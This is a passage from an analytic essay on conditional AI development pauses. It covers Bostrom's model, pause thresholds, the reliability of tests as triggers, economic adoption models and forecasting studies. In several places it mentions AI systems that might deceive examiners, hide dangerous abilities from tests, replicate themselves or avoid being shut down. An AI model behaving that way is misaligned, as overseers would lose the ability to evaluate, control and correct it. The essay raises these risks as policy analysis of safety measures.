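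Bostrom's constant annual death rate of 2.5% is the figure that most needs correcting. At that rate about 200 million people would die in the first year of waiting, but the real number is about 60 million, or 0.75% of the people now alive. The constant rate gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths early, since most people die old. For a short pause 0.75% is the better figure, and it lowers the person-affecting threshold from 20% to 7%, not far above the longtermist one. Using 20% therefore probably overstates how much the moral disagreement would matter in a pause of a year or two. The gap between the two thresholds widens again if the pause lasts for decades, because the people now alive grow older and die at a higher rate.

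Medical advances could also shrink that room. If doctors found a way to cut the death rate by 90% without superintelligence, *h* would drop to 0.25% and the person-affecting threshold to about 2%. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-aging treatment would justify much longer delays. So people who hold the person-affecting view count deaths among the living because of their values, but how many deaths a delay would cause is a question of fact.

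The hazard also differs from person to person. Judged by self-interest alone, someone who expects to live another 60 years has a threshold of about 14%, and someone who expects to live another ten has a threshold of 50%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable. Two people with the same ethics and the same forecast could therefore want different things because one is much older.

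### The swap test

With thresholds of 5% and 20%, both moral views favor going ahead when the risk is below 5% and waiting when it is above 20%, so values divide people only when the risk is in between. To test whether a particular dispute is about values or risk, each side could keep its own estimate of the risk but adopt the other side's values, and see whether either changes its mind. The table assumes that the speed-favoring side holds the person-affecting view and the caution-favoring side holds the longtermist view.

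| Speed-favoring side's risk estimate | Caution-favoring side's risk estimate | What happens when they swap values | What the dispute is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | Neither changes its mind | Risk |
| 10% | 10% | Each takes the other's position | Values |
| 10% | 30% | Both want to wait | Either would settle it |
| 1% | 10% | Both want to go ahead | Either would settle it |

When one side puts the risk at 1% and the other at 30%, their disagreement is mainly about risk, not values. A longtermist who puts the risk at 1% would go ahead, and someone who cares only about people alive today but puts it at 30% would wait. They need evidence, and the Forecasting Research Institute has studied what kind of near-term evidence would bring such people closer together. If both sides put the risk at 10%, they agree on the risk, and any remaining disagreement is about values.

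Even then a conditional pause can help. Two people who disagree about pausing when they put the risk at 10% will agree again if a danger sign raises their estimate above 20%, and they don't have to settle their moral dispute first. The trigger only has to be strong enough to meet the threshold of whoever is more reluctant to pause. The longtermist makes the larger concession, because development continues in the meantime at a risk they already consider too high.

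Values matter again in deciding how long to pause. If the risk starts at 30% and falls by a tenth each year, both sides want to pause. But the person-affecting side would resume when the risk reached 20%, after about four years, while the longtermist side would wait until it reached 5%, after about 17 years.

Few people hold either view in its pure form. The reader who recoded Bostrom's model also ran it for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. They could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6%. A modest concern for later generations is enough to make a mostly person-affecting view lead to nearly the same choice as the longtermist one.

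It is harder to say whether most people have that concern. In the same discussion, a commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not judge human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the plainest terms. The commenter also pointed to falling birth rates and to how little people save for the distant future. Another commenter replied that any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily. Both could be right, since people may care a good deal about humanity's survival and still care more about their parents. This evidence concerns only values, so to apply the swap test to the public, a survey would also have to ask the same people how likely they think catastrophe is.

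### Häggström's quarrel with Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström calls the position he finds in Bostrom's paper abhorrent because of how Bostrom values the outcomes. He does not accuse Bostrom of having become complacent about the risk, and notes that Bostrom still seems to think that building superintelligence too early could well cause human extinction.

One of Häggström's complaints is that Bostrom leaves out everyone who is not yet born. Bostrom said openly that he was doing this, but Häggström thinks a researcher is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially if the other half of the analysis may never appear. Bostrom answered similar criticism by saying that the person-affecting view can be one part of a more plausible ethics, and that it is worth finding out what each part implies.

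Häggström also thinks that Bostrom misrepresents what living people want. They want things besides more years of good life, and Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people do take risks for much smaller rewards. But if he is right, many people who care only about those now alive have a pause threshold far below 20%, because they don't accept that enough extra years can make up for any risk.

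The disagreement is about values, but it may matter less for the decision to pause than its tone suggests. Häggström, who is 58, writes as if he has a real chance of dying in an AI catastrophe before he is 65. If he put the risk at 50% and adopted Bostrom's values, he would still want to wait more than nine years, provided that the risk fell by 10% a year. The result that shocks him most, launching immediately even at a 95% risk, appears in Bostrom's basic table only where waiting does nothing to make AI safer.

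The swap test doesn't address Häggström's other main objection, that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström doesn't ask for everyone's agreement, since that would amount to a ban, but he thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This is a view about who may take a risk, and it applies whether the risk is 1% or 50%. Neither reassuring test results nor a deal between AI companies and campaigners would provide that consent. When a critic complained that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that patients make the final decision but can still use an analysis of their options. That is true of a patient who decides alone, but here some eight billion patients face a single operation and disagree about whether to have it.

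### Does waiting make AI safer?

People can also disagree about *r*, the rate at which waiting reduces the risk. This is a factual question, separate from how large the risk is now, but people debating a pause often confuse the two. The next table shows pause thresholds for several values of *r*.

| Yearly fall in risk (*r*) | Person-affecting threshold | Longtermist threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | 33% |
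| 3% | 45% | 14% |
| 10% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 1% |

A longtermist who comes to believe that safety improves by 1% a year instead of 10% should raise the threshold from 5% to 33%. Giving up longtermism but still expecting 10% progress would raise it only to 20%. If *r* is zero or negative, a temporary pause is never worthwhile, however high the risk. Someone could therefore think that AI has an even chance of killing everyone and still oppose a pause, while caring as much about the future as the people who want one.

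Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, might do harm, and several of them would lower *r*. Research might move to less scrupulous developers, or to the military if the rules exempt national security. Safety staff might spend their time on paperwork that reduces no real danger. Some others would raise *h* instead. For instance, a pause might leave the world exposed for longer to weaker AI systems whose dangers a stronger one could have helped to contain. Bostrom gives no probabilities, so the list shows only that *r* could be low or negative. He expects *r* to be highest just after developers have a system ready to deploy, so he would rather pause late than early.

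In two essays from November 2026, wolajacy and Grace disagree about a related danger, that a pause might never end. Fearing an AI winter, wolajacy argues that progress depends on better computer chips and on a huge rise in investment, which would be hard to restart once it lost momentum. Grace finds the fear of a permanent stop baffling. She compares it to the fear of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people won't forget about it.

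The disagreement matters a great deal even if the chance of a permanent stop is small. A longtermist might put the risk at 20%, expect it to fall by a tenth each year, and think that never building superintelligence would be as bad as extinction. A one-year pause would then be worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent were below about 2%. For a ten-year pause the limit would be about 10%, because the longer pause reduces the risk more. Grace says the chance is low, but "low" could mean 1% or 5%, which lead to opposite conclusions about a short pause. She might also reject the idea that never building superintelligence would be as bad as extinction.

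On the facts they give, Grace has the stronger argument about permanence. wolajacy accepts that chips would keep improving through an AI winter, so the cost of restarting would keep falling, which suggests a long delay rather than a permanent one. Suppose the winter lasts 20 years and safety research continues at the same pace. With the same 20% risk at the start, the chance of humanity reaching a good outcome rises from 80% to about 88%, so the longtermist should be content. But at Bostrom's death rate, almost 40% of the people now alive would die before the winter ended. People who hold the person-affecting view therefore have much more reason to fear a winter than longtermists do, unless the loss of investment also stops safety research.

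Grace's other claim, that regulating AI too little is far worse than regulating it too much, also depends on the reader's values. She thinks most badly designed rules would only slow AI down by accident, which she considers a minor harm. It is minor for a longtermist, but someone who counts only people alive today would agree only if they thought the risk was fairly high or were fairly optimistic about safety research.

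Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, comes closest to an argument that holds even if one's values change. He takes into account the harm that delay would do to people alive today and the risk that another disaster strikes first, and still thinks that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would hold AI back quite a lot as it became powerful enough to transform the world. He says that in any scenario where humanity can survive only by slowing AI down, people who oppose all restraint are in effect planning to die. But this assumes that slowing down would work. An opponent who thinks *r* is negative could reply that there are few such scenarios, because trying to slow down would make things worse.

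Carlsmith takes that possibility seriously, and most of his doubts are practical. Governments can track large stocks of chips but would find it much harder to monitor research into better algorithms. As algorithms improve, unregulated chips become more useful to whoever has them, so a pause may get harder to maintain each year. International control could also concentrate power in a few hands, and a badly planned slowdown could help authoritarian governments gain ground.

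He is more confident about what he calls building the brakes, or creating the ability to slow AI down in case stronger evidence shows that it is necessary. Preparing to stop requires giving up far less than stopping does, so someone who puts the risk at 1% today can support it if they think there is a fair chance they will learn they were wrong. People who expect any pause to backfire have less reason to agree. Some of the harms on Bostrom's list, such as a fiercer race between countries, could begin with the campaign for a pause, before any pause takes effect.

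## How good must the evidence be, and what is it worth?

Every danger sign comes from a test, and a test can raise a false alarm when there is no danger or miss a danger that is real. Suppose a test fires in 90% of the cases where going ahead would end in catastrophe and in 3% of the cases where it wouldn't. A positive result is then 30 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. This number, 90 divided by 3, is called the likelihood ratio of a positive result. A negative result occurs in 10% of dangerous cases and 97% of harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio is about 0.1.

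Likelihood ratios apply to odds. The odds of danger are the probability that it is real divided by the probability that it is not, so a 1% risk means odds of 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A positive result raises a 1% risk to about 23%, because odds of 1 to 99 become 30 to 99. Among 1,000 cases with a 1% risk, ten are dangerous, and the test fires in nine of them. It also fires in about 30 of the 990 harmless cases, so only nine of the roughly 39 alarms are real. Someone who thought the danger remote can therefore reasonably believe that an alarm, even from a good test, is probably false.

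### A trigger that both sides can accept

Each side will prefer the deal to its own plan only if the test could change its mind. If the test finds danger signs, the speed-favoring side's estimate of the risk must rise above its pause threshold, or that side would still want to build. If the test finds none, the caution-favoring side's estimate must fall below its own threshold, or that side would still want to stop.

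Suppose the threshold is 20% for the speed-favoring side and 5% for the caution-favoring side. These are the figures for the person-affecting and longtermist views, respectively, when waiting cuts the risk by a tenth each year. The next table applies them to the test just described and to a weaker test that catches 70% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases.

| Test | Starting estimates (speed / caution) | Speed-favoring side after a positive result | Caution-favoring side after a negative result | Who accepts? |
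|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, 3% false alarms | 1% / 30% | 23% | 4% | Both |
| Catches 70%, 10% false alarms | 1% / 30% | 7% | 12.5% | Neither |
| Catches 70%, 10% false alarms | 10% / 10% | 44% | 4% | Both |

For sides that start at 1% and 30%, the better test is only just good enough. To satisfy both, a test must catch at least about 88% of real dangers and give false alarms in no more than about 4% of harmless cases.

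Negotiators can move a test's cutoff, but reducing missed dangers increases false alarms, and vice versa. Imagine a test of 100 tasks in which completing at least 60 sets off the trigger, and suppose this cutoff gives the better test's error rates. Lowering it to 50 might catch 95% of dangers with 6% false alarms. The speed-favoring side would then put the chance of danger at only 14% after an alarm, so it would reject that cutoff. Raising the cutoff to 70 might catch 80% of dangers with 1% false alarms. The caution-favoring side would then still put the chance of danger at 8% after a negative result, so it would refuse. The two sides can negotiate over cutoffs close to 60, but a worse test might leave them with no cutoff that both accept.

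If both sides initially put the chance of danger at 10%, they disagree only about values, and even the weaker test is more accurate than they need. A test that caught 70% of dangers and gave false alarms in 25% of harmless cases would be enough. In this example, a disagreement about values is easier to settle than one about how likely the danger is.

Dividing a test's positive likelihood ratio by its negative one measures how far apart its two results push the odds. This ratio is about 290 for the better test and 21 for the weaker one. The ratio the two sides need is the gap between their thresholds multiplied by the gap between their risk estimates, with both gaps expressed as ratios of odds. Thresholds of 20% and 5% differ by a factor of 4.75, and estimates of 1% and 30% differ by a factor of about 42, so the two sides need a test with a ratio of about 200. When they agree on the risk,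 a ratio of 4.75 is enough, as long as the test's cutoff is in the right place.

Starting from a 30% probability of danger, the caution-favoring side expects the better test to fire only 29% of the time (27% from real dangers and 2% from false alarms). The speed-favoring side expects it to fire about 4% of the time. Both sides therefore think development will probably continue, and the caution-favoring side can accept this because a negative result would reassure it. Mongin's complaint about people who agree for contradictory reasons has much less force here than when one side agrees because it is sure the danger sign will appear.

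The side favoring caution also can't expect the test to raise its estimate on average without contradicting itself, because anyone who expects future evidence to do that should already have a higher estimate. An alarm would raise its estimate from 30% to 93% and a negative result would lower it to 4%, and these average out to 30% when weighted by how likely each result is.

### Where no test is good enough

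A longtermist who thinks humanity is very safe without AI may be impossible to satisfy. The longtermist threshold of 5% assumed a 0.5% chance each year that some other disaster would destroy humanity during the wait. If that chance is only 0.01%, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. Someone who puts the risk at 30% before testing would then need a test that misses no more than one real danger in about 430, and someone who puts it at 10% would need one that misses no more than one in 110. After a negative result on the better test, the first person would still put the risk at 4%, about 40 times the threshold.

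Running more tests makes a missed danger less likely but a false alarm more likely. Suppose developers use three tests, each as good as the better one, and stop if any of them raises an alarm. If the tests make their mistakes independently, all three will miss a real danger only once in a thousand times, which would satisfy even this longtermist. But the chance of at least one false alarm rises to almost 9%. Someone who first put the chance of danger at 1% would raise it to only 10% after an alarm, and would want to go on building. Independence is also doubtful, since a system that can hide a dangerous ability from one test can probably hide it from others.

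The other side can be just as hard to satisfy. Someone with a risk estimate of 0.1% and a threshold of 20% needs a positive likelihood ratio of about 250. Even a test that caught every real danger would meet that standard only if it gave false alarms in no more than about 0.4% of harmless cases.

All of this assumes that the two sides agree on how often the test is wrong, but they may not, because nobody can measure how often a test catches catastrophes that have never happened. If the caution-favoring side suspects that dangerous systems would deceive their examiners half the time, it should expect the better test to catch 45% of dangers instead of 90%. A negative result would then lower its estimate of the risk from 30% only to about 20%. If the speed-favoring side thinks the false alarm rate is really 10%, an alarm would raise its estimate from 1% to about 8%. So two people could accept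 the same trigger in principle and still need to settle a technical dispute about the test, though that is a narrower question than whether AI will kill everyone.

### What the evidence is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if it can wait for a piece of evidence. The engineer Ronald Howard set out in 1966 how to calculate it:

value of information = expected value of the best choice after seeing the evidence − expected value of the best choice now

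To apply this to a pause, let the harm from a needless pause be 1 and the gain from pausing when the danger is real be *L*. Someone who puts the probability that the danger is real at *P* should pause when *P* × *L* is greater than 1 − *P*, so their pause threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + *L*). A threshold of 20% corresponds to an *L* of 4, and a threshold of 5% to an *L* of 19.

At 1%, the speed-favoring side would go ahead without the evidence, so the test helps it only by prompting a pause that turns out to be needed. With the better test, the chance of a real danger and an alarm is 0.9%, and the chance of no danger and a false alarm is about 3%. The test is worth

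4 × 0.009 − 1 × 0.0297 = 0.0063

At 30%, the caution-favoring side would pause without the evidence, so the test helps it by sparing it a needless pause. The chance of no danger and a negative result is 67.9%, and the chance of a miss is 3%. The test is worth

1 × 0.679 − 19 × 0.03 = 0.109

Each side measures these amounts against what it would lose from a needless pause. If the pause would last a year, the better test is worth about two days of needless delay to the side that favors speed and about 40 days to the side that favors caution. The next table includes a perfect test for comparison.

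| Test | Speed, starts at 1% | Caution, starts at 30% | Speed, starts at 10% | Caution, starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Better | 0.006 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Perfect | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The weaker test is worth nothing to the sides that start at 1% and 30%, although it would change their opinions a good deal. An alarm would raise the speed-favoring side's estimate from 1% to almost 7%, but that side would still go on building. A negative result would lower the caution-favoring side's estimate from 30% to 12.5%, but that side would still pause. Since each side would do the same thing whatever the result, the test can't improve their decisions. It could still be valuable to someone else, such as a legislator who starts at 10%.

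This is why a study can resolve a lot of uncertainty without having much value for a decision. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines whether AI could improve itself faster and faster. It finds that learning how fast each unit of computing power becomes more productive at AI research would resolve 45% of the uncertainty, more than learning all the model's other inputs combined. But the answer is of no use to someone who would pause, or refuse to pause, whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming. The data are also poor, with published estimates of the rate differing by a factor of ten.

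The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who reasons by Bayes' rule and can choose how to respond. A conditional pause limits that choice, because the parties promise in advance to act on the result. Compared with following its own plan, promising to follow the weaker test is worth −0.07 to the speed-favoring side, which starts at 1%, and −1.08 to the caution-favoring side, which starts at 30%. Both sides would be glad to see the test results, but they would be unwise to promise to follow them unless refusing would leave them with the other side's plan.

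### When mistakes on both sides are permanent

The case for waiting is stronger when one choice can't be undone. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a wild area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. They found that waiting has an extra advantage, called option value, because people can learn more before deciding whether to build on wilderness they can't restore. This advantage exists even for people who don't mind taking risks. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year.

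Suppose that building AI now would be worth 1 if it is safe and −3 if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 20%. Building now looks worthwhile, with an expected value of 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2. But if waiting a year would show whether AI is safe and reduce the gain by a tenth, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. Waiting is worth 0.52 more only because the project can be abandoned if AI turns out to be dangerous.

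In the wilderness example, waiting preserves the option to build, but with AI it might destroy that option. Deaths during a pause are also permanent, and wolajacy fears that lost investment would be too. In the calculation above, building now is the better choice only if the chance that the pause becomes permanent is more than 72%. But if the chance of danger were 5% instead of 20%, a 6% chance of a permanent stop would almost cancel the advantage of waiting. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't settle the matter in favor of caution, because the choice depends on how likely each permanent loss is and how bad it would be.

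A conditional pause should try to preserve the options of stopping and of resuming. Before the trigger is met, developers should avoid steps that no pause could reverse, such as publishing a model that anyone can copy. During the pause, laboratories and safety teams should remain able to resume work afterward. A pause that sent all the researchers home would be harder to justify than one that let them keep studying existing systems.

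### Learning by waiting and learning by building

Some evidence arrives with time, without anyone building a stronger model. Safety researchers can study an existing one, and slow side effects may come to light. Other evidence comes only from building or using the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) calls these learning by waiting and learning by doing. Waiting delays the benefits, but building or using a dangerous technology may make it impossible to reverse. Some learning can require both, as when a side effect appears only after a powerful system has been in use for some years.

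The values in the table above limit what each side would give up for the evidence. If development has to stop while the better test runs, the speed-favoring side at 1% would accept a halt of only a little over two days. If development has to continue, the caution-favoring side at 30% should refuse if this adds even a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. On the assumptions behind that side's 5% threshold, a needless year's pause loses about half a percent of the value of a good outcome, and the test is worth only a ninth of that, which is less than a tenth of a percent. So a test with excellent error rates can still be unacceptable because of what running it requires. Agreement is much easier if developers can test an existing model while they continue other work.

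Stopping to collect evidence can also be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given ability in the world, from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger one. A pause in training stops only step hazard. If state hazard is 1% a month, the chance of catastrophe within a year is 1 − *e*^−0.12, or about 11%. If most of the danger comes from models already in use, a developer waiting for evidence would also need to restrict those models.

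Economists have built several models of how fast to adopt a technology while learning about its harms, and their conclusions depend heavily on how they assume people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn only from the passage of time. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some sectors that adopted it can't switch back. They suggest chatbots in schools as a possible example, since schools may be unable to stop using them even if they turn out to harm students' learning. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

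A sector should switch to a new technology when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful one. In the paper's numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%. If there is one, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. Damage runs from one to five times a sector's output. Under the paper's formula for updating beliefs, the 20% would fall to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40.

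In this example, the best policy is to adopt the new technology very slowly. If it improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60. A faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because its capacity for harm grows along with its usefulness, and because a short delay gives up less relative to the gains to come. Part of the delay comes from the assumption that the two technologies start out equally good. In the 2.6% case, the formula implies that no sector should adopt the new technology for about 18 years, until it is enough of an improvement on the old one to justify the risk.

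These dates also depend on a moral assumption. The model has a single representative household that never dies and discounts future output by 4% a year. A planner who cared only about people now alive might add Bostrom's 2.5% death rate to the discount rate. With that change, their formula brings full adoption of the faster-growing technology forward from almost 60 years to about 22. That is sooner than for the slower-growing technology, which reverses the paradox. This doesn't refute their argument for gradual adoption, but these dates shouldn't be used as evidence for a pause of several decades.

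Their model gives more support for making restrictions conditional than for pausing. They recommend letting low-risk sectors adopt the technology first and holding back those with the greatest potential for harm until the risk is low enough, an approach they call a regulatory sandbox. They find that firms that bear only part of the damage will adopt the technology too quickly. But the only bad news in their model is the disaster itself, so it doesn't show how a regulator should respond to an early warning.

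Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people learn about AI's harms by using it, rather than as time passes. His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it, so discovery is certain only with full adoption. Regulators then decide how much AI to allow in the second period.

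Suppose each unit of adoption brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI is harmful, does damage of 4, with the second period counting for 90% as much as the first. Without any learning, a regulator should allow AI only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If regulators learn from use and can reverse adoption, the limit rises to about 39%. Between 25% and 39%, a regulator who expects to lose in the first period should still allow full adoption in order to find out whether AI is safe. (The manuscript has algebra slips in some of its final formulas, so these figures come from its payoff equations.)

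If adoption can't be reversed, the answer depends on how worried the regulator was to begin with. At a 20% chance of harm, the best first-period adoption is about 69% instead of the full adoption that would be right without learning. At 27%, it is about 44% instead of none. Learning makes an optimistic regulator more careful and a moderately pessimistic one more willing to experiment. Gans also considers laboratory learning, which doesn't depend on adoption and corresponds to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption. His results for the first period are as follows:

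| | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption can't be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning through use** | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| **Laboratory learning** | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Readers who favor speed could take this as a reason to release AI widely and learn from the results. They may be right about job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, the harms Gans has in mind. People react to AI in ways that a laboratory can't reproduce, and society would survive the first period and could change its policy. But after extinction there would be no second period in which to apply the lessons. For catastrophic risks, learning through use makes sense only if smaller failures come first and resemble the large one closely enough to serve as a warning.

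The two models are also about adoption, while a conditional pause would usually restrict the development of stronger systems. A company could train a dangerous system that no business had adopted. Laboratory testing of a new system is safe in Gans's sense because it requires no adoption, but someone must still build the system first.

Koh and Sanguanmoo include both kinds of learning in their model, where a regulator oversees a firm that may know more than the regulator and that cares too little about harm to others or too much about its own gains. They show that the best policy in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period and changes as new information arrives.

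The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. A firm that wants to go faster has to stop at the cap. A firm that goes slower probably has private information that makes it cautious, and since the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, its caution benefits everyone else too. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what the firm knows. Among policies with this worst-case guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

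A conditional pause resembles such a speed limit, with a cap that stops rising after bad news. The theorem is a good argument for letting the rules respond to evidence, but it assumes that the regulator can see how far the firm has gone and can enforce the cap. It also doesn't determine where the cap should be for AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo think, with hindsight, that the 2023 call for a six-month pause was premature, since stronger systems hadn't caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. Someone who favors caution could answer that several harmless years were likely even if the danger is real, so those years are little evidence against it (their likelihood ratio is close to one).

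### What evidence is worth in a race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how competition affects safety, leaving out learning about harm. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match or surpass humans across a wide range of mental tasks. In the paper's model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

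When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in a summary from the public policy school UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they can put more into both safety and speed.

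In this model, good evidence of danger may be worth very little to a single firm. Suppose that when the danger is real, a pause by every company would bring a gain of 4, but one company pausing alone would bring only a tenth of that because its rivals would carry on. Its threshold for pausing alone would then be 71% instead of 20%. Starting from a 1% probability of danger, it would need a test result with a likelihood ratio of about 250 to justify pausing alone, compared with 25 for a joint pause. If its rivals would take its place, *L* would be zero, and no evidence could justify stopping alone. The same test result could be valuable to a group of companies that could pause together.

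Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that the race can be halted only if developers themselves bear the losses from ruin, and calculates how much private liability would restore the option value of waiting. A court probably could not collect damages after an extinction, so the liability would have to take effect earlier, for instance through compulsory insurance. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety gives its competitors a reason to slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off. A conditional pause could be such a commitment, but only if rivals believe that the firm will stop when the trigger is met.

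## Would near-term evidence change anyone's mind?

A trigger can bring the two sides together only if both would react to it. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, paid 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for evidence that would change their minds. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree in advance on what evidence should persuade each of them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

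Nine of the 11 "skeptics" were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and the other two were specialists. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. They debated on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view.

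All participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median estimate among skeptics rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% by the end, while the median among concerned participants fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI after GPT-4 came out, not to anything the skeptics had said.

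A 2022 tournament had a similar result. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing good arguments, left specialists and superforecasters about where they started. Opponents in other fields don't often convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had tried adversarial collaboration and found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. The Institute's team published its own study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (2025).

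### Why eight weeks of argument changed so little

The researchers considered four explanations. The evidence went against the simplest one, that the groups had not engaged with each other or had misunderstood each other's arguments. Concerned participants could explain that skeptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong quickly, and that killing everyone is hard. Skeptics could explain why systems with very different goals might all try to gain resources and avoid being shut down.

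Different expectations about the years up to 2030 explained little of the gap, while expectations about the more distant future explained more. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform humans at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median skeptic's forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the median concerned participant's was 2045. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population, skeptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Skeptics put most of that risk after 2100. Someone with that view gives up little by accepting a rule that stops development only if the danger comes early.

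The last explanation was a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. Skeptics distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning and assumed the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something as new as advanced AI, and pointed out that the arrival of humans had wiped out many less intelligent species. Skeptics said they would take real demonstrations of dangerous abilities more seriously than theory. That is encouraging for a conditional pause, because its trigger is usually some kind of demonstration.

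### How to score a crux

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions that took about ten minutes each to forecast, and gave four questions about an hour each. For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the risk each person should assign if the event didn't happen.

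They scored each question by its value of information, which here means how much the answer should improve a person's forecast. Let *p* be the person's present estimate of the risk and *c* the chance of the event. If the estimate would become *y* after a yes and *n* after a no, then

value of information = *c* × *D*(*y*, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*n*, *p*)

where

*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*))

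*D* measures how much accuracy a forecaster loses by staying at *p* when the evidence supports *q*. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and gives an event a 35% chance. They will raise their estimate to 28% if the event happens and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. Learning whether the event happens is worth about 2% as much to them as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will occur. Questions of this kind were among the better ones in the study.

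Ronald Howard defined the value of information by how much it improves a decision. This measure is different, because a question can score well on it without changing what anyone wants to do.

The second score, value of discrimination, applies to a pair of people. It compares how much they disagree now with how much they should expect to disagree once they know whether the event happened. That expectation uses a compromise between their two estimates of how likely the event is. A positive score means that learning the answer should bring their views closer together, and a negative score means it should move them further apart.

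### The best shared crux

The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. It was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. Such a finding is close to the trigger the anonymous researcher had in mind in 2023.

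Even so, it was expected to close only about 5% of the gap for the median pair, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk at 0.20% and would move to 0.22% after a yes or 0.196% after a no. Yael put it at 22.9% and would move to 30.5% or 19.4%. A yes would therefore widen their gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 30, and a no would narrow it to about 19. (The report gives the average improvement as 1.2 points, but the forecasts it lists work out to about 1.0. The 5% comes from the logarithmic score.)

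Whether they should expect the gap to narrow depends on whose odds they use. Yael gave the sign a 31.5% chance of appearing, and at those odds the average gap stays at 22.7 points, because nobody can expect evidence to lower their own estimate on average. At Blake's 15%, the average gap falls to about 20.9 points. So this crux narrows the gap mainly if the skeptic is right that the sign probably won't appear.

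That makes it an awkward trigger for a pause, because the two sides would move further apart, at least in percentage points, if the danger sign appeared, and closer together if it didn't. The sign could appear at any time, but its absence can't be confirmed before the end of 2030.

### One trigger for two kinds of worry

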